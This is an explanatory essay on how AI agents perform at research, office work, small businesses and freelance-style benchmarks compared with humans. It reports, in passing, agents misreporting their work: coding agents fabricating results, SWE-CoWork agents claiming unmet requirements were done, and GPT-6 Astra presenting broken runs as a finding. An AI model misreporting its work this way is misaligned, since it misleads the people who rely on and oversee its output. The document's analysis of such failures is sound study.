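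The agents then abandoned those hypotheses on very little evidence. The one working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six ways to detect unusual data, rejected them all within 14 hours, and spent much of the remaining time on a paper arguing that the approach couldn't work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". In the earlier example of weekly attempts, one failed week lowers the probability that a problem is solvable only from 50% to 44%, because a week's work would probably have failed even if the problem were solvable. A small experiment on a handful of invented cases is similarly weak evidence that an idea is wrong.

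The agents had other AI systems review their drafts, but the criticism didn't help much. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and never went back to look for a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

These agents were more honest than agents trying to raise a score. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating, and the agents dropped marketable claims when the evidence went against them. *Into the Unknown* (2026) cites earlier research in which coding agents fabricated results or reported invalid ones in roughly 80% of tasks.

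Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that AI had written the papers. Conference reviews are also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of the accepted papers. But a score of 1 or 2 out of 6 is well short of acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made many of the same mistakes, although it used up its budget in just over two days. They disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. Their agents had no option to report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged the negative paper.

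### Choosing between proposals

Researchers have to choose a project before there are any results to judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Guessing would score 50% on average, and the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5's score is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance.

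The human figure depends heavily on how Baig and colleagues built the test. At first, the researchers' agreement was only 53%. It rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the high-confidence judgments. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five raised it to 77%. The experts hardly agree on which proposal is better in an ordinary pair, so a model can't be expected to agree with them much either.

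Newer models haven't clearly improved. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports a November rerun in which two other new models scored near chance. GPT-6.2 Astra is a successor to the model that solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) had a similar impression from users' reactions, that the model can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wants.

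A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. That may explain some of the difference from TasteVal, where the model could run an experiment before committing to an answer. The tests also differ in how they judge success, since TasteVal uses experimental results and TASTE uses the researchers' preferences. Nobody carried out the TASTE proposals to see if the researchers were right. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a larger set of 1,099 proposals from conference submissions, but its labels also come from opinions, in this case reviewers' soundness scores.

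### The missing property, the field and the novelty required

The results so far line up as follows:

| Task | Had anyone already succeeded? | Fixed score or check? | AI's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three famous open problems | No | Yes | Settled |
| Ten faults in small models (Chen and colleagues) | No | Yes | Beat one-try human ideas |
| Designing experiments (Sherburn) | Yes | Yes | Beat the best expert attempts |
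| Inventing a training technique (Owen and Bye) | Yes | Yes | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Two open research questions (Kirgis and colleagues) | Yes | No | Rejected |
| Choosing between proposals (Baig and colleagues) | Not applicable | No | 60%, against 77% for people |

Whether anyone had already done a task doesn't predict whether AI succeeded at it. AI settled problems that nobody had solved and failed at two kinds of task that people had completed. Whether the task had a fixed score or check is a better predictor, though the training technique is an exception.

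Novelty doesn't explain the order very well either. The Riemann hypothesis had gone unsolved for more than 160 years, and solving it presumably took more new thinking than writing a publishable paper about personas. One could reply that the open problems needed a long search with existing tools rather than new ideas. An AI-written program for graphics processors fits that description. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, it beat the best human versions by over 15%, and the experts who had set the task found its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

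The field probably does matter. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found what looks like a clear acceleration in solutions to the problems on the Erdős list, a large collection of open questions in mathematics, although the historical baseline is shaky. It also collected records for seven optimisation problems, such as compressing text and improving a chess program, and found no clear acceleration by August. These problems are also precise and checkable, and further improvement isn't guaranteed, so something else must explain the difference. People may have already found most of the easy gains in the optimisation problems.

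Comparing studies within AI research removes most of the difference in field. Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents that reduced the ten faults and the ones whose papers the authors rejected, so the model doesn't explain the difference in results. The first group had a score after every half-hour of training, while the second had to judge whether an idea was still worth pursuing. This is the best evidence here that having such a score matters. But the first group also had an easier task, since it competed with ideas that took people at most eight hours, while the second had to match months of work.

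A better test would give the same agents the same research question twice, once with a score and once without, and have the same experts grade both results. *Into the Unknown* instead separates the choice of research direction from the work that follows. Its agents get their direction from a scientist who has already written a paper on the subject, so poor work is probably not due to the choice of direction.

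## One-off tasks and continuing responsibility

A contestant who has handed in a program for the parcel problem never has to think about it again. Even the research agents that worked for six days were finished once they submitted a paper. An employee who finishes a task stays in the job and has to deal with whatever the work causes later.

Suppose the cookware shop keeps its developer on after the €7 fee starts on 1 June. On the first Saturday, a restaurant calls because it was charged €7 when it should get free shipping, and the developer stops other work to correct the error. In September the carrier raises its prices, and the average cost of shipping an order goes from €6.60 to €7.30. The carrier's notice goes to the accountant, who files it. With 2,000 orders a month, the shop now loses €600 a month on shipping, and the loss will continue until somebody thinks to compare the fee with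 the shipping cost.

In November the sales manager wants a weekend of free shipping and the warehouse manager wants changes to the packing plan, both by Friday. The developer has time for only one and picks the free shipping. In the rush, the announcement goes out to 4,000 customers without an end date. The developer can correct the checkout in a minute but can't take back the email. By January the shop has signed up five more restaurants, and the developer regrets typing the exempt restaurants' names directly into the program, because every new agreement now means changing the code.

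None of this is hard to program. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) separates technical difficulty from organisational difficulty, which comes from working among people whose roles, decisions, information or interests matter. The carrier's notice adds a separate difficulty, because nobody asked the developer to act on it. *AutoBuddy* (2026) describes a test of how well an agent handles such unassigned work, in which the agent gets one employee's workspace in a simulated company and has to find out what needs doing.

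METR's published time horizons provide little information about such work. One of the main researchers behind them notes that most months-long work requires collaboration, but none of the test tasks involves interacting with a person. If an AI system had a time horizon of three years, the measurements couldn't show whether it can do a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or do the whole job alone.

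### Errors that add up

Small error rates matter more in longer work. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and the steps are independent, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 50 steps without a mistake about 61% of the time, and 100 steps about 37% of the time.

Real mistakes are rarely independent, because one misunderstanding can cause many of them. An agent that doesn't know about the sales manager's phone promise will charge that restaurant wrongly every time and may charge all the others correctly. Suppose an agent misunderstands one job in ten and gets a tenth of the steps in that job wrong, but makes no mistakes in the other nine. It gets 99% of all steps right and completes about 90% of its 100-step jobs without a mistake, compared with 37% if the same number of mistakes were independent.

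The formula also treats every mistake as permanent. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes lowers its lasting error rate from 1% to 0.1% per step, and so completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Programming agents can often do this because faulty code tends to produce an error message. But checking afterwards could not have recalled the email to 4,000 customers. Irreversible mistakes are one of the 16 features that METR counts as "messiness" in real tasks.

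Agents have become much better at long sequences of actions. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported in August that an agent called Sai had completed 73% of a set of multi-step tasks on a working computer, while GPT-5.6 Sol had completed about 63%. If such a task took 100 independent steps and any mistake made it fail, a 73% success rate would require 99.7% reliability at each step. The agent probably makes mistakes more often than that and recovers from many of them.

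### Work that needs success rates above 98%

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what an error costs. Suppose an agent takes over the shop's refunds and nobody checks them. It saves €3 of staff time per refund, but a wrong refund costs the shop an average of €150 in lost money and customers. At a 2% error rate, the expected loss is €3 per refund, which cancels the saving, so the agent is worth using only if it handles more than 98% of refunds correctly. Checking every refund would catch some errors but use up part of the €3.

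Agents can handle only much shorter tasks when high reliability is required. In early 2025, the best models succeeded half the time on software tasks of about an hour, but 80% of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes. Epoch AI extended METR's curve, which relates success rate to task length, and estimated that a 99% success rate would require tasks of less than a minute. On that curve, doubling the length of a task roughly halves the odds of success. The odds are 1 to 1 at a 50% success rate and 4 to 1 at 80%, so the task has to be about a quarter as long. At 99%, the odds are 99 to 1, so the task has to be about a hundredth as long, or about 36 seconds.

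Epoch AI called this extrapolation naive. Time horizons have also grown since then, about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026 alone. People aren't perfectly reliable either. METR's human testers completed only about half of the hour-long tasks, although some lacked the expertise or gave up early, which METR's pay scheme encouraged.

A small test cannot measure very high success rates. An agent that is 95% reliable has an 8% chance of a perfect score on 50 tasks. To be 95% confident that the true rate is above 98%, a tester needs 149 tasks without a failure, or 299 to be equally confident that it is above 99%. METR similarly estimates that measuring a time horizon at a 99% success rate would take about 300 tasks for each range of task lengths.

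Those tasks must be varied, or the test may leave out the kind that the agent would fail in actual use. Three hundred ordinary refunds won't show what an agent does with a customer who paid half the price with a gift card. The tasks must also be free of errors. If 2% of them are broken, even a perfect agent scores only 98%, and METR points out that every model's estimated time horizon at 99% reliability would then be zero. At least 16% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified have serious flaws, so it could never have shown whether a model was reliable enough for the refunds.

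### Simulated workdays

In November 2026, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Claude Fable 5.2 seemed almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. Mollick added that this leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one of many tasks. The ORGWorld benchmark tests the same model on work closer to an office job.

EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a benchmark of 56 simulated companies, each with nine workplace systems, a handbook of 29 documents and 15 simulated colleagues. The agent works at a company for a simulated nine-hour day. It answers routine requests according to company procedure while advancing projects that involve several departments, and new tasks and events can arrive at any time. Software checks the agent's work, and the agent passes the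 day only if it fulfils every required responsibility and takes no forbidden action.

Claude Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%, or 39 and 31 of the 56 days if each model worked each day once. Of the other 16 models, 13 passed less than 20%.

The pass rule makes models look further apart than they are. Suppose a day had 20 independent duties. A model that got each one right 98.2% of the time would match Fable 5.2's score, while one that got each right 92% of the time would pass only 19% of its days. The strict rule still makes some sense for an employer, because someone has to find the duty that the agent missed.

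The seriousness of a 30% failure rate depends on how often a person would pass, and most office workers forget something now and then. ORGWorld's days also test less than a year at the shop would, because an agent that takes a shortcut one afternoon doesn't have to work around it months later.

Several other tests show what goes wrong within such days. One problem is having many tasks at once. Microsoft's *CORPGEN advances AI agents for real work* describes a benchmark from early 2026 that put up to 46 tasks into one six-hour session. Microsoft reports that the share of tasks agents completed fell from 16.7% to 8.7% as the number of tasks rose from 12 to 46. That is about two tasks out of 12 and four out of 46, so the busier agents completed more tasks but left far more unfinished.

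Agents also lose track of what they have promised or still need to find out. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gave 11 models 101 programming assignments in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, who each knew some of the requirements. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests for new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Agents failed to follow up on postponed questions, and 31% of the requirements they reported as done failed their tests.

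Missing information doesn't fully explain those results. When Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and a model called Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start, they passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no more assignments. If errors were independent and every requirement had the same chance of success, raising the pass rate from 63% to 79% would have raised the share of completed assignments from 8% to about 28%. Most assignments therefore probably contain something that these agents get wrong even when they are told it in writing.

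Working among an employee's ordinary files seems to be a smaller problem. In *WorkWorlds* (2026), agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria when experts had prepared the materials, and 68.0% when the agents had everything the employee could see, including company databases and history that existed before the task.

### Two shops and a café

A few companies have let agents run real businesses for months. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the lunchroom of the company's San Francisco office, with help from the start-up Andon Labs. The first phase lasted about a month and used Claude Sonnet 3.7. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss.

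In the second phase, weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Claudius now ran on newer models and could see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. This raised prices and lengthened waits, but it made Claudius's promises realistic. Anthropic concluded that it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy, since procedures help employees avoid mistakes that others have made.

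Adding a manager helped less. A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic points out that Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. Both agents also welcomed an employee's proposal to fix a price for onions to be delivered in January, until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. An agent checking another's work will miss many mistakes if both tend to make the same ones.

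Andon Labs then tried larger businesses. It gave Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, $100,000 and instructions to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy for its staff and then lost track of it. One worker came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged training for months, but recommended firing the worker only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules. The shop had made no profit by August. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

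An agent called Mona manages the company's Stockholm café, which opened in April 2026, and human baristas make and serve the coffee (Brooks 2026, *The barista is human*). Mona did well at setting up the business. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and got a permit for outdoor seating. It did worse at the daily routine, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore 2026). On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins.

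Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs thought Mona forgot its earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Other purchases were unrelated to memory. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of 120 eggs that Mona ordered for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, where the eggs would probably have exploded.

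By mid-May the café had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken in $5,700. Much of that spending may have been set-up costs, but sales haven't picked up since. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running Mona's model cost as much as the café took in, or more.

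The losses are weak evidence about AI. Many new shops run by people also lose money, and there was no comparable café with a human manager and the same budget. Luna's model is also well behind the best models of late 2026. The forgotten policy and the gloves are better evidence, because a human manager with the same budget would be unlikely to make those mistakes.

### Learning from repeated attempts

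A human café manager would probably order the right amount of bread by the third week. Using a model doesn't normally change it, so an agent can learn on the job only from what is in its context window or from notes it saves and rereads. Luna had the policy in its memory but didn't search for it.

Epoch AI tests this kind of learning with EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play a long board game with a campaign that rewards strategy. As of August 2026, models played reasonably well from the start but improved little or not at all from one game to the next. The benchmark covers only one game, and learning from its campaign may be harder for a model than learning from a baker's delivery notes. Agents can build on earlier attempts when each one is scored quickly, as happened when agents spent 48 hours reducing faults in small models, but a café manager gets no such scores.

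Claudius's improvement between the two phases doesn't show learning of this kind either, because people gave it a newer model, better tools and new procedures after seeing what went wrong.

### Splitting a job into checkable tasks

A company could reply that it doesn't need an agent that can hold a job, because it can reorganise the work. The shop could divide its developer's job into short tasks with clear results, such as comparing the carrier's prices with the fee on the first of each month, or updating the list of exempt restaurants from the signed agreements. An agent could do each task without any memory of earlier work. The monthly comparison alone would have stopped the €600 losses within weeks.

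Good evidence supports this reply. Project Vend did better once Claudius had to follow procedures. A separate agent for T-shirts and other merchandise succeeded, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of roles. Epoch AI also notes that automation has often required companies to reorganise their work.

However, a list of tasks covers only what its author foresaw. Even a sensible checklist for a lunchroom shop would have left out the law on onion contracts, and the shop was lucky that a colleague knew about it. Short tasks still need context, too. Epoch AI gives the example of an email about a possible job, which takes minutes to answer if you know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free. And if the combined result is bad, somebody has to work out which task caused the problem.

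All this takes up the time of the people who assign the tasks. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* that at Anthropic, 80% of the delays in sessions with Claude come from agents waiting for a person, and the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. An idle agent costs little, so the delays may not matter much in themselves. But if each piece of work needs ten minutes of somebody's attention, that person can handle at most 48 pieces in an eight-hour day, however fast the agents are. Better agents will need help less often, but METR expects them to fail in more complicated ways, so halving the number of interventions may reduce the time spent on them by less than half.

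The reply is therefore strongest for work made up of many similar cases, such as refunds, where one set of instructions covers thousands of them. It is weaker for the developer's year, because nobody had listed the expensive problems. Even there, agents could take over most of the hours while a person watched for unlisted problems, which would save the shop a lot of money even though no agent would hold the job. But according to polling by Epoch AI, most people who use AI at work still use it mainly for only part of a task.

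## Tests built from real jobs, and the work they cover

Businesses have long split jobs into tasks by hiring freelancers. If the cookware shop wants a 3D model of a new pan for its website, it can send a brief and some photographs to a freelancer, who returns the finished files a week or two later. The freelancer needs to know little about the shop and isn't responsible for how the pan sells. A project like this is close to a benchmark item, except that no program can check whether the 3D model looks good.

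Since 2025, several groups have built benchmarks from freelance projects or from tasks that professionals consider typical of their work. The table compares four of them. Hours are averages for a human professional, and scores are the best by any AI system at the time.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Information supplied | Grading | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320, written by experts in 44 occupations; 7 hours | Only what the task needs, plus the web | Experts compare the result with a professional's | 74% (February 2026) |
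| Remote Labor Index | 240, mostly past freelance projects; 29 hours | Only what the task needs, plus the web | People compare the result with a professional's | 2.5% (October 2025), 41.3% (November 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 480, written by bankers, consultants and lawyers; 2 hours | Much more than the task needs, but no web | An AI judge applies a rubric | 30% (February 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | 11, from Epoch AI's own work | About what a new employee gets | A rubric of what Epoch AI expects from employees | 65% (October 2026) |

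These percentages measure different things. GDPval's 74% is the share of tasks on which experts judged the AI's work better than a professional's (60%) or equal to it (14%). The Remote Labor Index also counts whole projects. Epoch AI's 65% is an average of partial credit, so an AI could score 65% without finishing any task. The table therefore doesn't show that AI is better at Epoch AI's work than at freelance projects.

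OpenAI based GDPval on the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP). It picked occupations in those industries that involve a lot of digital work and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client from a price list. Mercor, a company that sells data for evaluating AI, made APEX-Agents. One of its tasks is to work out which employees of a food manufacturer are most ready for a digital training programme.

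The Remote Labor Index is the only one of the four that mostly uses work clients had already paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought old projects from freelancers, each with its brief, input files and finished product, for $41 on average. The original projects had cost $633 on average, though half cost $200 or less. For one of the longest, a freelancer spent 60 hours turning photographs of earbuds into a 3D model and five animations.

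### What the tests keep from exams

Every project in the Remote Labor Index is known to have a solution, because each one comes with a professional's finished work. GDPval's experts also completed their own tasks. It is less certain that every APEX-Agents task can be solved because, according to Brand and Burnham, experts completed only a sample of the tasks and Mercor used AI models to make them harder.

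The tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are also largely self-contained. For the Remote Labor Index, the freelancers who had done the work supplied the briefs, and Mazeika and colleagues asked them for anything that was missing. Brand and Burnham consider self-contained tasks more realistic for freelancing than for office work, since freelancers usually have little context anyway. APEX-Agents is less tidy because it hides the relevant files among duplicates and half-finished projects, though its instructions are complete.

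Web access can make an old task easier. More than half of GDPval's tasks involve research, and about 5% assume a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if that period were still in the future, so a newer model can look up what happened.

In all three benchmarks, the goal also arrives in one complete message, so the models don't have to get it out of a client.

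Grading is the least exam-like part of the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a rubric for each project, but found that work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They therefore had three trained evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's for each project and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agree 94.4% of the time.

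The evaluators reached that level of agreement when the best agent was completing 2.5% of the projects. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. At a pass rate of 41%, they would agree only about half the time. The evaluators may well be reliable, but their agreement on obvious failures doesn't show how well they can judge the closer cases that newer models produce.

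Epoch AI's tasks differ from contest and benchmark tasks in more ways. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that require a model to gather its own context and use ordinary office tools. Some also leave part of what counts as good work unstated. For example, a model that designs a graphic has to infer the organisation's style from earlier graphics. The tasks are still known to be solvable, because Epoch AI's employees do them regularly.

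### The Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3%

The best agent in October 2025 completed 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index, or six of its 240 projects. The agents had only one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Some worked on a Linux computer, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they used less capable free alternatives. Others used a command line with a few built-in tools for images, video and voice. If the video tool garbled the text in an animation, the agent usually failed the project even if it had planned the animation well.

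The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, which made the benchmark, then installed more software and allowed much more time. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 4%. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score, also about 4%. The Center for AI Safety later reported that the leading score before its July update was 4.17%, or ten projects. That was four more projects than in October, which could easily be luck, so neither the better conditions nor the newer models had made a clear difference by then.

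The first large rise came in July 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% that month. The centre had also given it stronger scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and provides its tools. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives the July score as 16.1%. Both scores could be right if they count different sets of projects. The benchmark has 230 private projects and 10 public ones, and 38 of all 240 is 15.8%, while 37 of the 230 private ones is 16.1%.

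Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety graded the July results, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Anthropic itself reported the next record in November. The launch table in its *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at 41.3%, equivalent to 99 of 240 projects. Three other models in the table scored between 17.9% and 21.3%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both at about 21%.

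Anthropic notes that Fable 5.2 ran at high effort, a setting that lets a model do more work before it answers, but includes no such note for the other three scores. If the other models ran at a lower setting, part of the 20-point lead comes from the extra effort. Even so, the rise from 6 projects to 99 in 13 months is far too large to be luck, and the early upgrade to the tools had almost no effect by itself. Better models are probably the main cause, although better scaffolding may help only once a model is good enough to use it.

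The automation rate counts every project equally, whatever its price, so a rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of the benchmark's paid work by value. At least 120 projects cost $200 or less. If all 99 successes were among them, they would be worth at most $19,800, about 14% of the $144,000 total. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate the dollar value of the completed projects and a measure called "autoflation". Autoflation is the percentage by which the total bill would fall if each project were done at the human price or the cost of a successful AI attempt, whichever is lower. An agent that does a $200 job for $10 lowers the bill by $190, while a failed attempt leaves the bill unchanged.

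The rate can also make AI look worse than it is. The evaluators compare each attempt with work that a professional finished successfully, and the set leaves out freelancers' ordinary failures. A second freelancer with the same brief would sometimes misread it or do a worse job, so people wouldn't score 100% either. GDPval has the same problem. A 74% rate of wins and ties doesn't mean that the other 26% of the AI's work was unusable, since some of it was merely worse than an expert's.

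### Eleven tasks at Epoch AI

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI tested six leading models on 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about the same context as a new Epoch AI employee. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

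Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. They did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse on work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did poorly even on the clearly defined work.

In the graphic design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style but missed the pattern and produced a cluttered graph, with too much information for a reader to take in. One of Epoch AI's designers made a clean, simple chart for the same task. The designer's skill lay partly in knowing what to leave out, since presumably nothing in Fable 5.1's graph was hard to draw.

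GPT-6 Astra made a more serious mistake in a small trial experiment. It had to test other AI models, but it set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22% of the runs ended before the model could give any answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which could have misled anyone who read only the write-up.

Hong and colleagues concluded that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. But revisions can be small or large, and most offices revise first drafts. Even the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of human-written code that their projects had already merged. A fairer comparison would give the same 11 tasks to new employees and grade their first drafts with the same rubric. Given the mistakes above, the models' work would probably still score lower, but perhaps by less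 than 35 points.

Epoch AI also dropped chart-making from the test, and began to partly automate it in its daily work, because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable basic chart in one try. If chart-making had stayed as a twelfth task with a perfect score, and all tasks counted equally, the average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. More importantly, Hong and colleagues could no longer have said that every task failed.

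Humanity's Last Exam began with a similar filter, since its organisers rejected questions that models could already answer. If a test drops each task that AI masters, it will contain only tasks AI can't do, however many it has dropped. The remaining tasks can still show what AI has yet to learn, but an estimate of how much of Epoch AI's work AI can do needs to include the dropped tasks too.

Chart-making shows how quickly AI can become able to do a task. In the article-rewriting test that Epoch AI published in February, Claude Opus 4.5's first draft had no graphs. Eight months later, basic charts had become routine for AI, but well-designed graphics were still too hard. An employer may count both as a single duty, "making the graphs".

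The next generation of models also fell short of the standard for an employee. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch's overall measure of AI ability, and none met the standard. These pass-or-fail results don't show how much the models had improved since October, because a model that went from meeting 65% of a rubric to meeting 90% would still have failed.

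### How a high rubric score can leave nothing finished

A model could average 65% by finishing 65% of its tasks perfectly and getting nothing right on the others, which would save an employer a lot of work. It could also average 65% by getting 65% of every task right, but then every piece of work would need repairs. As Hong and colleagues describe them, the leading models are much closer to the second case.

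Suppose each task has a rubric of ten items, all of which the work must meet before a client will take it. If the items are independent and equally likely to be met, misses add up as they do over the steps of a long job:

| Rubric items met | Tasks with all ten items met |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A rise from 65% to 80% adds about 10 finished tasks in every 100, while a rise from 80% to 95% adds about 49. A company that can use only finished work would hardly notice the first improvement, but the second could change how it operates. Hong and colleagues therefore expect a much larger economic effect as AI reaches the human standard on more tasks. The same pattern may be one reason scores have risen faster than the economic effect.

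The actual path may be less smooth, because some items are harder than others. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models met mostly the easier ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run. If a model always meets nine items and never meets the tenth, it scores 90% but completes no tasks. A single advance that let it meet the tenth item would let it complete them all.

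A rubric score also doesn't show how much work it would take to fix the errors. A person can correct a misspelt label in seconds, but to fix Astra's trial experiment, someone would have to discover that the limit was too low and then rerun part of it. A rubric might count each error as one missed item.

Rubrics can also leave out what a client cares about, as Mazeika and colleagues found with design projects. Anthropic's launch table contains a small sign of this. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the rubric and another model met 61.2%, but the other model had a slightly higher Elo rating, 1800 against 1785. Elo ratings come from comparing pieces of work in pairs. A 15-point gap means the higher-rated model should win about 52% of the time, so the two models were about equally good in direct comparisons.

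### Which work becomes a benchmark

Even a perfect rubric can only assess the work included in the test. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford measured how closely agent benchmarks match the US labour market. They compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with 1,016 occupations in O*NET, the US government's database of what people do at work.

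Some benchmarks contain thousands of nearly identical tasks, so Wang and colleagues drew tasks from each benchmark only until new ones stopped adding kinds of work. An AI model labelled each of the 10,288 sampled tasks with the kinds of work and skills it involved. To check these labels, two people labelled 90 examples themselves, and their agreement with the model was around 90%.

Most of the tasks turned out to be programming or other work in the group that O*NET calls "computer and mathematical". This group accounts for 7.6% of US employment. The benchmarks largely neglected several fields in which most tasks are also digital:

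| Field | Share of tasks that are digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal work | 70% | 0.3% |

Physical labour explains only part of the mismatch. A model can read a contract as easily as a computer program, and a lawyer's time costs at least as much as most programmers'. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to "methodological convenience". Benchmark makers prefer tasks they can describe in writing and results they can easily verify. Management is harder to test this way because its objectives are often unclear and the consequences of decisions may take months to appear.

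The mismatch was similar for skills. Benchmarks mainly tested two skills, getting information and working with computers. Together these represent less than 5% of employment when Wang and colleagues weight each skill by its importance in each job. The benchmarks largely left out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

Another of their measures, which counts a category as covered if even one task falls within it, gives a more favourable impression. Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the categories of work and 85.4% of the categories of skill. By this measure, a collection with ten thousand programming tasks and one negotiation would cover negotiation, although one task is too few to judge whether AI negotiates well.

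GDPval had the widest coverage of any single benchmark. Its 220 public tasks covered 47.8% of the work categories and 58.5% of the skills. The Remote Labor Index covered 21.7% and 17.1%, but Wang and colleagues could examine only nine of its projects, so its true coverage is probably much wider. Their collection also leaves out APEX-Agents, whose 480 tasks would have added to the small share of legal work. The exact shares are therefore already out of date, and they are based on the number of tasks, not on how much attention developers give each benchmark. Neither problem is large enough to explain the strong emphasis on programming.

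Even when a benchmark's makers set out to represent the economy, their selection rules can exclude parts of it. Mazeika and colleagues began with Upwork's 64 categories of work. Their rules left 43, and the finished benchmark covers 23. They also removed some of the 550 projects they had collected from freelancers, and ended with 240 after adding some from elsewhere.

The cookware shop could have contributed its 3D pan, but little else it might pay for would qualify. The benchmark excludes physical work, such as photographing the pans at the warehouse. It also excludes work that takes weeks to evaluate, such as improving the shop's ranking in search engines. Back-end programming, such as the code that calculates the shipping charge, doesn't qualify because evaluators inspect the results in a web browser, and this code produces nothing they can see there. The benchmark also excludes projects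 that require talking to people, such as a design job in which the designer shows the owner a few sketches before choosing one.

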